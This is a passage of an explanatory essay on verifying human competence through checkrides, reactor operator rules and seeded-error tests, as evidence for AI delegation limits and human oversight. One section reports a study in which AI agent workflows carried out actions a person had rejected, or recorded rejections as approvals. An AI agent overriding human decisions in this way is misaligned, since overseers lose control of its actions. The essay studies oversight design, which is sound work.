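# Checkrides, licensing exams and demonstrations as verifiable evidence of human competence

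## What checkrides and licensing exams are, and why they matter for limits on AI

Checkrides, licensing exams and other practical tests establish whether a person can do a job by having that person do part of it in front of an examiner. Regulators rely on them for pilots, reactor operators, ships' officers and doctors. These tests matter for limits on AI because firms and governments now hand AI systems decisions that people used to make, and people who stop making a kind of decision may lose the ability to. Rivals might one day agree to limit how much they hand over, and each would then need evidence that the others were complying. Tests of what people can still do without AI could provide some of that evidence.

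The broader concern is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture bit by bit, without any single seizure of power, as AI takes over the work and decisions through which they exercised it. Each step can make sense to the firm or ministry that takes it, and one that holds back alone may lose ground to its competitors. This is why there is interest in delegation limits, rules that restrict which decisions, or what share of them, a firm or state may hand to AI. For example, two states might agree that a human officer must decide whether to intercept an unidentified aircraft.

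Such a rule does little good if the officer can no longer judge the case. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use an economic model to show that a better automated checker can lead an organisation to keep its staff less practised, even when the organisation bears the full cost of its errors, because staff skill adds less while the checker works. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how to maintain or verify that competence.

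### Decision records, recency rules and demonstrations

The obvious evidence of compliance is a decision record. This is a log, signature or statement that a firm or state offers as proof of who or what made a decision, such as the officer's signature under an interception order. Such records can cover every decision and cost little, but a signature establishes only that somebody signed. An opinion article, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, argues that reviewers who have lost the skill to do a job without the AI protect nobody by approving its output. European data protection regulators already reject token reviews of automated decisions, and expect a reviewer to have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the data. A log can show that a reviewer had the authority, but it probably cannot show that they had the knowledge.

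A recency rule requires a person to have done the task a set number of times within a recent period. An inspector checks compliance by counting entries in a duty list or logbook. The count is evidence of practice, though an uneventful shift counts as much as a hard one.

In a demonstration, a person performs a set task while an examiner watches and grades the performance against a written standard. An inspector can observe the ability directly, and can remove the AI first to test unaided competence, meaning what a person or crew can do when a named AI or automated aid is unavailable. But a demonstration doesn't show that a limit on delegation to AI is being followed, because a ministry could keep fifty officers who pass every year and still let software decide every case.

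### A US checkride, step by step

A checkride is a pilot's practical test, made up of oral questions and flying in an aircraft or simulator. The test for a US private pilot certificate in a single-engine airplane is a convenient example.

The applicant must first log at least 40 hours of flight time, including 20 with an instructor and 10 solo, according to *Aeronautical experience* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. One of the solo trips must cover at least 150 nautical miles, with landings at three places.

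The eCFR's *Prerequisites for practical tests* requires an applicant to have passed a knowledge test in the previous 24 calendar months and to have a medical certificate, a signed application and an instructor's endorsement. The instructor certifies in the endorsement that the applicant has trained for the practical test within the last two calendar months, is ready for it, and has corrected any weaknesses the knowledge test showed. A named professional has therefore vouched for the applicant before the examiner sees them fly.

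The examiner grades from a public document, *Private Pilot for Airplane Category Airman Certification Standards* (2023), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation. The FAA brought its test standards into federal regulation with *Airman Certification Standards and Practical Test Standards for Airmen Incorporation by Reference* (2024), and the current private pilot edition took effect on 31 May 2024, according to the FAA's list, *Airman Certification Standards*. The private pilot standards divide flying into areas of operation, such as navigation or emergency operations, and each area into tasks. Tasks consist of elements of knowledge, risk management and skill, each with its own code, so an applicant and an examiner who disagree about a grade can at least point to the same element.

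On the ground, the examiner questions the applicant about weather, airworthiness, the planned route and the aircraft's systems. The FAA tells examiners to build scenarios that combine tasks, such as one where a weather decision changes the airplane's performance calculation.

In the flight test that follows, the applicant makes a steep turn, a full circle at about 45 degrees of bank. They must stay within 100 feet of the entry altitude and 10 knots of the entry airspeed, hold the bank angle within 5 degrees, and come out within 10 degrees of the entry heading. In slow flight, the airspeed may rise up to 10 knots above the chosen figure but may not fall below it, because any further loss of power at that speed would set off the stall warning. On a cross-country leg that the applicant navigates by landmarks and precomputed headings, the airplane must reach each checkpoint within five minutes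 of the estimate.

An examiner can read all of those off an instrument or a clock, but other parts of the test depend on the examiner's opinion. The eCFR's *Practical tests* lists sound judgment among the conditions for completing the test. The FAA also wants examiners to introduce realistic distractions and to fail any task in which the applicant neglects proper decision-making.

A checkride tests a mix of aided and unaided skills. The FAA expects applicants to show that they can manage an autopilot or flight management system if the airplane has one. But for the instrument tasks the applicant wears a device that blocks the view outside, and in the emergency tasks the examiner simulates an engine failure. Anyone who writes a test for people who work alongside AI will likewise have to decide, for each task, whether to allow the AI. Supervising a system and working without it are both skills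 worth testing, and a pass in one is poor evidence of the other.

An applicant who fails any area of operation fails the whole test. The examiner or the applicant may stop the test after a failure, or earlier because of weather or a fault in the aircraft. The applicant keeps credit for the areas already passed if they complete the rest within 60 days. The eCFR's *Retesting after failure* requires an instructor to give the necessary training, judge the applicant proficient and sign a new endorsement before a retest. An applicant who passes every area ordinarily receives a temporary certificate, and the FAA sends the permanent one later.

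### How reactor operators combine practice with testing

A checkride tests skill on a single day, and that skill may fade before the next test. US nuclear regulation addresses this with a recency rule for reactor operators, who are licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the eCFR's *Licenses*, an operator at a power reactor must perform the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position they will return to, before resuming the job. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift, and a representative of the plant must certify that the operator has completed them.

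Reactor operators follow a continuous requalification programme in cycles of at most 24 months. They must pass a comprehensive written exam in each cycle and an operating test every year. The eCFR text also requires plants to have operators practise for events that rarely happen at a well-run reactor. Operators must practise for loss of coolant and loss of electrical power every year, if the plant's design makes these events possible. Every two years, they must also practise for the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction, so rehearsing the failure of automation is already a condition of keeping this licence. Plants may use a simulator for much of this practice if it closely resembles the real controls.

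The recency rule and the annual test each make up for a weakness in the other. An operator can satisfy the recency rule with seven quiet night shifts and never face an abnormal event, but the examiner can include one in the annual test. The test covers only a sample of skills, on a day operators can prepare for, so the shifts add evidence that the operator has been doing the job between tests.

The plants give these tests themselves, and the NRC observes some of them. Under the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance*, an inspection procedure in effect since January 2025, inspectors at a typical site observe four training or examination sessions and collect the exam results each year. Every two years, a team of at least two inspectors spends roughly 96 hours on the whole programme and observes an operating test. The plant must also keep the written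 exams, the operators' answers and the graders' evaluations until the licence comes up for renewal. These records document performances that an outsider had the chance to attend.

Gan and Gan report that an airline pilot may not serve without at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. Because that window moves forward every day, it prevents the long gaps that the NRC's count by calendar quarter allows. On paper, a reactor operator could work seven shifts in the first week of January and seven in the last week of June and remain active throughout, despite a gap of more than five months. However, a pilot's three takeoffs and landings are a small sample compared with a reactor operator's 56 hours at the controls, and the count doesn't show how much of the flying the autopilot did. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 audit in which the US Department of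 Transportation's Inspector General found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand.

A recency rule in an agreement on AI would therefore protect unaided competence only if it counted unaided work, and someone would have to log which work was unaided. Gan and Gan suggest applying the whole reactor scheme to people who check the output of automated systems: a minimum volume of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who drops below the minimum. They would set that minimum by the share of errors people must be able to catch, rather than by hours. This seems right, although it is harder for an outsider to audit than a duty list.

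### Terms for judging a test

Validity is how well a test result reflects or predicts performance in the real task. For example, the FAA announced in its August *Airman Testing Community Advisory* (2026) that from 26 October its knowledge test for airline transport pilots would drop all questions about the Bombardier Q400, a turboprop. The agency's reason was that airlines no longer fly turboprops. A candidate could have answered all of those questions correctly and shown little about their readiness for the aircraft they were going to fly.

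Examiner agreement is how closely different examiners grade the same performance. Suppose an applicant drifts 110 feet off altitude in a steep turn and corrects within a second or two. One examiner might fail the task because the drift exceeded the limit, while another might overlook it because it was brief. A written tolerance reduces such disagreement but doesn't eliminate it. The FAA has recently rewritten practical questions in its aircraft mechanic tests to rely less on subjective questioning, but it has also given examiners more discretion over which answers to accept.

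A false pass means passing someone who is below the standard. For example, an examiner may ask for one steep turn in each direction. An applicant who holds altitude in only half of all steep turns will get through both about one time in four, if the two attempts are independent.

A false fail happens when someone who meets the standard fails the test. It is more likely than it looks, because failing one area means failing the whole test. The single-engine private pilot test has 11 areas of operation. If results in the areas were independent, an applicant skilled enough to pass each one 98% of the time would still fail about one checkride in five (1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20). A student pilot would then need more training and a second test. In an agreement between rivals, a false fail could start a dispute with a side that had kept its word. A false pass would let a side that had lost the ability continue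 to appear compliant.

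## Whether to audit who made the decisions or who could make them

An auditor checking a delegation limit would naturally start with decision records, and would then have to find out whether the people who signed them made the decisions. In the claims records of a large US health insurer, for example, a name was little evidence that the person had decided the claim.

### How Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 denials

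In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported on internal records of Cigna, an insurer that covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

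One patient, a Maryland physician, received a letter denying payment for a $350 blood test. The medical director who signed it had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Reviewing those claims at five minutes each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. After the patient appealed twice, an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified.

Former executives told ProPublica that a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these tests. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million. A firm or state under a delegation limit would face a similar temptation, because paying people to judge each case costs far more than having them sign off on it.

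Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. But the former doctors' account fits the company's own monthly scorecards, which list how many cases each medical director handled.

### What an auditor would have to confirm

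To confirm that a person made a decision, an auditor needs a complete log, proof of the person's identity, records of how long they spent and what material they saw, and evidence that they could have refused. A firm can supply all of these even if the person didn't really make the decision.

The log's completeness is difficult to verify because an auditor can't find a missing entry by reading the log. The auditor needs a separate count of outcomes, such as payments made or aircraft intercepted, to compare with the number of entries.

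Sometimes there is no log to check. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to give their pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Three years later, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General audit that Gan and Gan cite, found that the agency had not determined whether airlines had done so. Only two of the nine randomly chosen airlines that the auditors visited analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. So a regulator with legal authority over every US airline could not say how much work its licence holders had handed to machines, and a rival state with less access would probably do worse.

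Proof of identity shows only whose credentials the system accepted. Someone else may have used them, or software may have acted through the person's account. Even a perfect identity check would have found nothing wrong at Cigna, where the doctors submitted the denials themselves.

Time spent is more informative, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a firm that expects an auditor to look at timing can disable the approval button for the first four minutes of each case. The log would then contain plausible times whether or not anyone had read the case.

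The auditor also needs to know what was on the reviewer's screen. Cigna's doctors saw no patient records, according to the former employees. A system can log every page it displays, but not whether the reviewer understood it. Even a reviewer who reads everything may defer to the machine. Gan and Gan cite research in which people using imperfect decision aids, including experts, followed incorrect advice, and training did not prevent it. An auditor might ask reviewers to write down their reasons, but AI systems can now write plausible reasons for each of 300,000 cases.

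Finally, the person must have been able to refuse. Formal authority to refuse is not enough, because an employer can discourage people from using it. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

A refusal also has to take effect. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other programs. Part of the audit used public workflows from n8n, a tool for linking software steps into an automatic process. The researchers ran each workflow twice on the same case, approving the action once and rejecting it once, and intercepted the output before it reached the outside world. Of 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the action after a person had rejected it. One published a social media post, and another entered its rejection branch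 but then recorded the item as approved. All four contained an approval step, so an inspector who checked only for that step would have passed them.

Approvals failed too. In CrewAI, a framework for building agents, Deng and colleagues found that 336 of 672 approved actions never happened after the software paused and resumed, although all 672 rejections held. In another framework, Agno, a bank transfer went through after the person had withdrawn approval. The team looked for cases where failure seemed likely, and they caution that their results do not estimate how common such faults are in practice. The results do show that an honest person and an accurate log are not enough, because the software may not do what the person chose.

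### Humanwashing

Such failures may be accidents, but firms also have reasons to exaggerate the human role. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) defines humanwashing as describing an AI system as having a "human in the loop" to present it in the best light, without explaining what the human does. The term is modeled on greenwashing, misleading advertising about a product's environmental benefits.

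European law has sometimes rewarded the practice. Certain rights under the General Data Protection Regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a firm may avoid them by adding a human reviewer. Regulators reject token reviews, but they first have to discover them. Wilson and colleagues add that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. They see this as an incentive to claim a human in the loop without further explanation.

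Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green also objects that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human reviewer, and avoid accountability for the harm. If that is right, a delegation limit checked only by signatures might do more damage than having no limit, because each side would gain a document that appeared to prove human control.

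A more awkward reason to expect humanwashing is that human reviewers may make decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which humans and AI working together performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. A firm that believes its reviewers make decisions worse will want to keep them as reviewers in name only.

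### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The EU AI Act is the most prominent law that requires human oversight of AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, contains the current wording. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The company that supplies the system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

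- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to competent people who have the necessary training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

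The strictest version applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under Article 12, the logs for these systems must include when each use started and ended and who verified the result. The Act sets no such minimum for other high-risk systems, so their logs do not have to show who the overseer was.

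None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their text. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as employment or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

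The amendments also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but the European Union explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any individual's level. However, the European Commission's draft guidelines reduce one incentive for humanwashing because, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, adding a human to a process does not remove a system's high-risk status.

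The amendments did not close the gap that Gan and Gan pointed out, and the Act still sets no test for overseers. For the systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, inspectors may enter premises, examine records and question staff, but their listed powers do not include making an overseer perform a task. The Commission must write guidelines on applying both articles and could describe such a test in them. Until it does, a deployer can probably offer a training certificate and a job description as evidence of competence.

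### How to make decision records more reliable

Decision records deserve some credit because they exposed Cigna. Reporters could see from counts and average times, without any patient's file, that the doctors could not have reviewed the claims properly. ProPublica later reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives had asked Cigna for documents, joining several state and federal regulators examining the practice. A test of the doctors' medical knowledge would not have revealed the inadequate reviews, since they may well have been excellent doctors.

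Cigna kept those scorecards to manage its own staff, so it had good reason to make them accurate. An auditor should ask for records a firm already keeps for its own use, such as payroll, productivity figures and building access, because a log that exists only for the auditor is easier to tailor. This advantage may not last, since a firm can stop collecting productivity figures if it knows they will reach a rival.

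Tamper-evident logs guard against a different kind of cheating. The software attaches a short code to each entry, computed from that entry and the code before it. If someone alters an old entry, its code and every later code stop matching. A firm could send the latest code to its rival each evening. This would reveal nothing about the decisions, but the firm could not later rewrite the entries without detection. However, an entry that was false when the firm made it would still have a valid code.

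Override rates, the share of AI recommendations that people reverse, are evidence of whether reviewers use their authority. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to survey these rates. If reviewers reverse none of 50,000 recommendations, they may be approving everything unread, or the AI may be very good. If it is wrong once in 10,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would reverse only five of the 50,000. A firm could also raise its rate by telling staff to reverse a few harmless decisions each week.

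Seeded errors, known errors planted among the real cases, make the rate easier to interpret. If an auditor plants 40 and the reviewers catch two, the reviewers are missing errors, however good the AI is. An auditor can also use Deng and colleagues' method and run the same case through the system with an approval and then a rejection, to see whether the outcome changes. Both checks are more like demonstrations than records, because the auditor watches something happen.

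### What demonstrations add

An auditor who watches a demonstration doesn't have to trust anyone's account of the past. If the result is in doubt, the auditor can set another case the next morning, whereas nobody can rerun the two months in which Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 denials. A new agreement could also begin with a demonstration, before either side had any records to inspect.

Direct observation can reveal weaknesses that pilots' accounts of their own flying do not. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General described a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80% of whom reported that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Researchers then had them fly using only basic instruments and graded them on a five-point scale, where the FAA's standard required a four. Average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs down to 2.4 for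 holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. Thirty pilots is a small sample, but the results suggest that a survey of hand-flying habits would have falsely reassured a regulator.

Records of past performance can mislead in the same way, because they describe people working with the AI. In a numerical example from Gan and Gan's economic model, an organisation with an excellent automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, and one with a weaker checker detects 86.8%. When the checkers first fail, the first organisation detects only 21.5% of errors and the second 75.0%, because the first gives its staff no routine practice. These figures come from a model rather than measurements, but they illustrate how an auditor who read only the routine records could prefer the less prepared organisation.

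Demonstrations also need less confidential material, because an auditor can write an imaginary interception or insurance claim and no one has to hand over real ones. A state's officers might still reveal their procedures as they work, and a rival would learn from a poor result where the state was weak. But states already accept something similar at sea, where foreign inspectors have ships' crews perform drills.

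But the auditor must control the conditions. One pilot authorised to conduct evaluations for the FAA told the Inspector General's auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. The rules allowed this for many manoeuvres, so passing did not show that a pilot could manage without automation. To test unaided competence, the auditor has to specify which aids candidates may not use and make sure they are off.

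The two kinds of evidence compare as follows.

| | Decision records | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | A firm can invent or omit entries, and AI can write convincing reasons. Tamper-evident logs prevent only later changes. | A firm can coach, substitute or secretly assist candidates, but has to do so while an examiner watches. |
| Confidentiality | Individual cases may expose patients, customers or military operations. Totals and average times expose much less. | Invented cases protect real ones, but performances may reveal procedures and weaknesses. |
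| Cost | Cheap per decision once the system exists. Checking entries against real outcomes costs more. | Expensive per person, because each test takes up examiners, staff time and sometimes a simulator. |
| Timeliness | Continuous, though an auditor may not read an entry until months later. | Current on the day of the test, and less informative as time passes. |
| Relevance to a delegation limit | Direct, if the entries are true and the software obeyed the person. | Indirect. A pass is evidence that people could decide, and not that they did. |

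### Certified crews that decide nothing

The last row of the table gives the main objection to relying on demonstrations. Suppose a state has promised that officials will decide all visa applications, but it keeps fifty officials who only train for the test and lets software decide every case. Inspectors could examine all fifty as often as they liked, with honest examiners and difficult cases, and would never find the violation, because even an accurate test shows only that the officials can decide applications, not that they do.

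Airlines already come fairly close to this arrangement. Their pilots hold valid certificates and pass regular checks, while automation does most of the flying. This is legal and has helped to make flying safer, but it means that a valid certificate is weak evidence of who flies the aircraft on an ordinary day.

A certificate could also become a new form of humanwashing if a government answered every complaint about automated decisions by pointing to its fifty excellent officials. The worry about gradual disempowerment is that people lose influence, and skilled officials have none if nobody consults them. Their skill would still let the state take the decisions back, which it might otherwise be unable to do, but that is a weaker guarantee than keeping control.

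One reply is to add a recency rule requiring each official to have decided a minimum number of real cases unaided in the past quarter. This would prevent the state from keeping a team that only trains. The auditor would again need decision records, but far fewer of them. If each of the fifty officials must decide 20 cases a quarter, the auditor has 1,000 entries to check rather than millions. The rule protects the officials' skill, but it doesn't limit the share of decisions that software makes, because the state could give officials only those 1,000 cases and automate the rest.

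Another reply is to choose candidates at random from the people on duty, on a day that the state does not know in advance. If the fifty certified officials sit in a training centre while untrained clerks approve the software's output, the inspectors will test the clerks. This works much better than drawing from the declared roster of people who hold the role, because the state writes the roster. The number of people to draw depends on how many unqualified ones the auditor wants to be able to detect. But a random draw would not catch competent officials who are on duty and only watch the software work.

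The most promising reply is to pair the tests with a sample of records. An inspector could pick thirty past decisions and ask the official named on each to decide a similar case without the AI. Officials who can't do this probably didn't make the decisions attributed to them. The inspector would also trace each original decision to its outcome, to check that the software did what the official chose. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an official who passes might still have approved the original case without reading it.

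A demonstration can also measure how long a real decision takes, which allows the kind of calculation that exposed Cigna. Suppose that even the fastest officials need ten minutes per application when unaided. Fifty officials working six hours a day could then decide at most 1,800 applications. If the state issues 40,000 decisions a day, software must have made over 95% of them, or at least no official can have given them the attention that the test required. Inspectors could reach this conclusion without opening any files, using only the number of officials, their hours and the total number of decisions. The state could dispute the ten minutes, especially if the agreement lets officials use AI to gather information, so the two sides should measure the pace under whatever conditions the agreement allows.

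What to audit therefore depends on what the parties have promised. If they promise to keep enough people able to take over from the AI, demonstrations are the best evidence, and a modest set of practice records can support them. If they promise that people will make a certain share of the decisions, records have to be audited. Demonstrations would still help by catching a state that logs more decisions, or harder ones, than its officials are able to make.

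## Writing the standard and deciding how many people to test

Suppose two states have each promised to keep enough visa officials who could take over if the software that screens applications became unavailable. Checking this by demonstration requires a test. Its designer names the task and the errors that candidates must catch, lists which aids they lose and which they keep, and sets a time limit. The designer then prepares the cases and sets the pass mark. The last step is to draw people at random from the roster. The pass mark comes after the cases because setting it earlier would mean guessing how hard they will be.

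### Naming the task, the aids and the time limit

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), guidance on exams for new reactor designs, starts from a list of what operators must know and be able to do. Experts can rate each task for frequency, difficulty, importance and risk. The plant then records which items it will test and why it left out the rest. In an agreement between rival states, the omissions deserve scrutiny, because a state could leave out the tasks its officials perform worst.

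The NRC expects exams at these plants to be smaller than today's because safety will depend less on the operators. That is reasonable for a reactor designed to need little human action, but the same reduction would defeat the purpose of a test of unaided competence. If software already does most of the officials' job and the designer bases the task list on their current work, the test will cover only the tasks they still do. The list should cover the work they would have to take over from the software.

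Each task also needs a limit that defines failure. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would have complied, so the standard must also give the pressure by which the pump has to be running. "Detect forged documents" also lacks a limit. A standard with limits would require an official to flag at least 90% of applications containing a forged bank statement and no more than 5% of genuine ones, at ten minutes per application.

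Gan and Gan want the designer to specify what information people would still have during an interruption, which is harder than switching off one tool. If an official loses the software's fraud score but keeps its summary of the file, that summary may already omit the suspicious details. Gan and Gan also point out that a reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material, so removing the first model does not make the reviewer independent.

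The test cases should also match the reason the software is unavailable. During a power failure, officials handle ordinary applications. If the state withdraws the software because forgers have changed their methods, officials face unfamiliar applications, and a good score on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how they would cope.

The time limit should match the time available for the real decision. If an unidentified aircraft is twelve minutes from a city, an officer who needs twenty minutes to identify it has failed, however good the reasoning. Gan and Gan's model covers accuracy but not speed, so they would record decision times separately. NRC inspectors mark a test task as flawed if it has no time standard, and consider it probably too hard if it takes more than 45 minutes.

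### Scoring detection with d′

Much of the work that people would take over from AI consists of telling errors from correct cases. Gaube and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human monitoring of AI in this way, as a search for cues that something is wrong. Psychologists have a standard measure for such tasks, the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and Gan and Gan build their method on it:

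d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of forged applications that the official flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine ones that the official flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64.

In the model behind the formula, each application gives the official some impression of how suspicious it is. Genuine applications produce a bell curve of impressions, and forged ones produce a second curve further up the scale. The curves overlap, and the official flags everything above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but doesn't change d′, the distance between the two peaks. Someone who flags at random has a d′ of zero, because their hit rate equals their false-alarm rate.

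Detecting 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate requires a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. An official who catches 90% of forgeries but flags 40% of genuine applications has a d′ of 1.53. If the examiners counted only hits, both levels of performance would look equally good, and an official who flagged every application would look perfect.

Overall accuracy is no substitute for measuring each type of error separately. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a study of people who make decisions with AI, warns that identical results can conceal different patterns of error. In a test with 100 forged and 100 genuine applications, an official who misses 20 forgeries scores 90%, the same as one who catches every forgery but wrongly flags 20 genuine applications.

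False alarms are also a serious problem when errors are rare. If 1% of 10,000 applications are forged, an official who meets the standard will catch 90 forgeries and wrongly flag 495 genuine applications. Tests can influence how readily people flag cases. In the UK, everyone who reads breast screening X-rays must take part in PERFORMS, which issues a set of sixty test cases twice a year. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, describe an optional extra set that concentrated on harmless features which readers too often refer for further investigation. The 317 readers who took the regular sets both before and after the extra set recalled significantly fewer cases afterwards.

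The agreement has to fix the false-alarm rate, because a state can raise its detection rate without any extra skill by accepting more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, an organisation with a moderately good automated checker detects 50.0% of errors when the checker is off, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The same staff detect 78.9% if they tolerate a 20% false-alarm rate. Accepting more false alarms may be sensible in an emergency, but a promise to "detect 90% of errors" means little if it doesn't specify the false-alarm rate.

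Testing the same people with and without the checker shows how much each contributes. The squares of d′ add up when the sources of evidence are independent. In the illustration, staff with the checker catch 91.1% of errors and have a squared d′ of 8.96. Without it, their squared d′ is 2.71, so the checker contributes 6.25. To catch 90% unaided, they would need a squared d′ of 8.56, about three times their current level. Gan and Gan would also score the checker alone on the same cases. If people gain less from the checker than its own score implies, they may be deferring to it when they should use their own judgment, or they and the checker may be relying on the same evidence.

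The measure has a weakness that a rival could exploit. It assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport security officers inspect images of bags, under normal instructions and under instructions to flag more readily. Their d′ was lower when they flagged more, although it should not have depended on the threshold. A likely explanation is that prohibited items vary in difficulty, which widens one of the curves. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a more general index:

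dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the curve for harmless cases divided by the width for cases with a target. If s is 1, the formula reduces to d′. For baggage screening, Sterchi and colleagues suggest an s of 0.5. In a task like that, a firm could improve its d′ by telling staff to flag less. The parties could prevent this by running a pilot to estimate s, or simply by requiring a minimum hit rate as well.

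### Preparing cases and planting errors

Candidates need cases they have never seen, with independently established answers. Breast screening has a good method for this. According to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the organisers of PERFORMS and a panel of experienced radiologists choose difficult cases and use the biopsy report to mark the position of each cancer. Harmless cases take longer to confirm, since everybody may have missed a tumour. One research team accepted a scan as clean only if the patient showed no evidence of cancer for at least two more years.

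For visas, the bank that issued a statement could confirm whether it is genuine. Some decisions can't be checked this way, so the designer will need several experts to judge each case independently. If the experts disagree about a case, examiners can't fairly grade anyone on it. But a designer who throws out every disputed case ends up with a test that is easier than the job. The NRC's guidance recommends writing more items than the test needs and, ideally, trying them on people who resemble the candidates, to see how difficult each item is and whether it separates the skilled from the unskilled.

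Real errors are often too rare to test people on. *Look how far we have come*, an article on training for breast screening, reports roughly 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in rich countries, and notes that audits of ordinary work can take several years to classify a reader. At 10 per 1,000, a reader would have to read images from 10,000 women to see 100 cancers. A test designer can instead seed as many errors as the test requires.

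Seeded errors test only whether candidates can detect the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An official might catch every forged bank statement and never notice a genuine one that belongs to a different person. The planted errors may also be cruder than real ones, or share some accidental mark that candidates learn to look for. A good score is therefore evidence only about the kinds of error planted, and the agreement should list them.

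The setting also affects the result. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 clean ones into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The scans carried fictitious names, and no radiologist reported noticing a planted scan. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in ordinary work.

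People probably set a higher threshold for reporting a target when they expect targets to be rare. Laboratory research supports this explanation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of cases, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. The false alarm rates in Evans and colleagues' study, 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, also fit this explanation, although the difference could be due to chance. Their figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so sensitivity may have been lower in routine work as well, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

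An official who catches 90% of forgeries in an exam where half the applications are forged will therefore probably catch a smaller share at a desk where one in a hundred is forged. Planting errors in live work gives a more realistic figure. Many airports already do this by projecting stored images of weapons onto scans of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes. To test unaided competence, the state would also have to turn off the AI during the shift. Somebody must also stop the planted cases before they have consequences, as Evans and colleagues did by keeping theirs out of any official report.

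### Setting the pass mark

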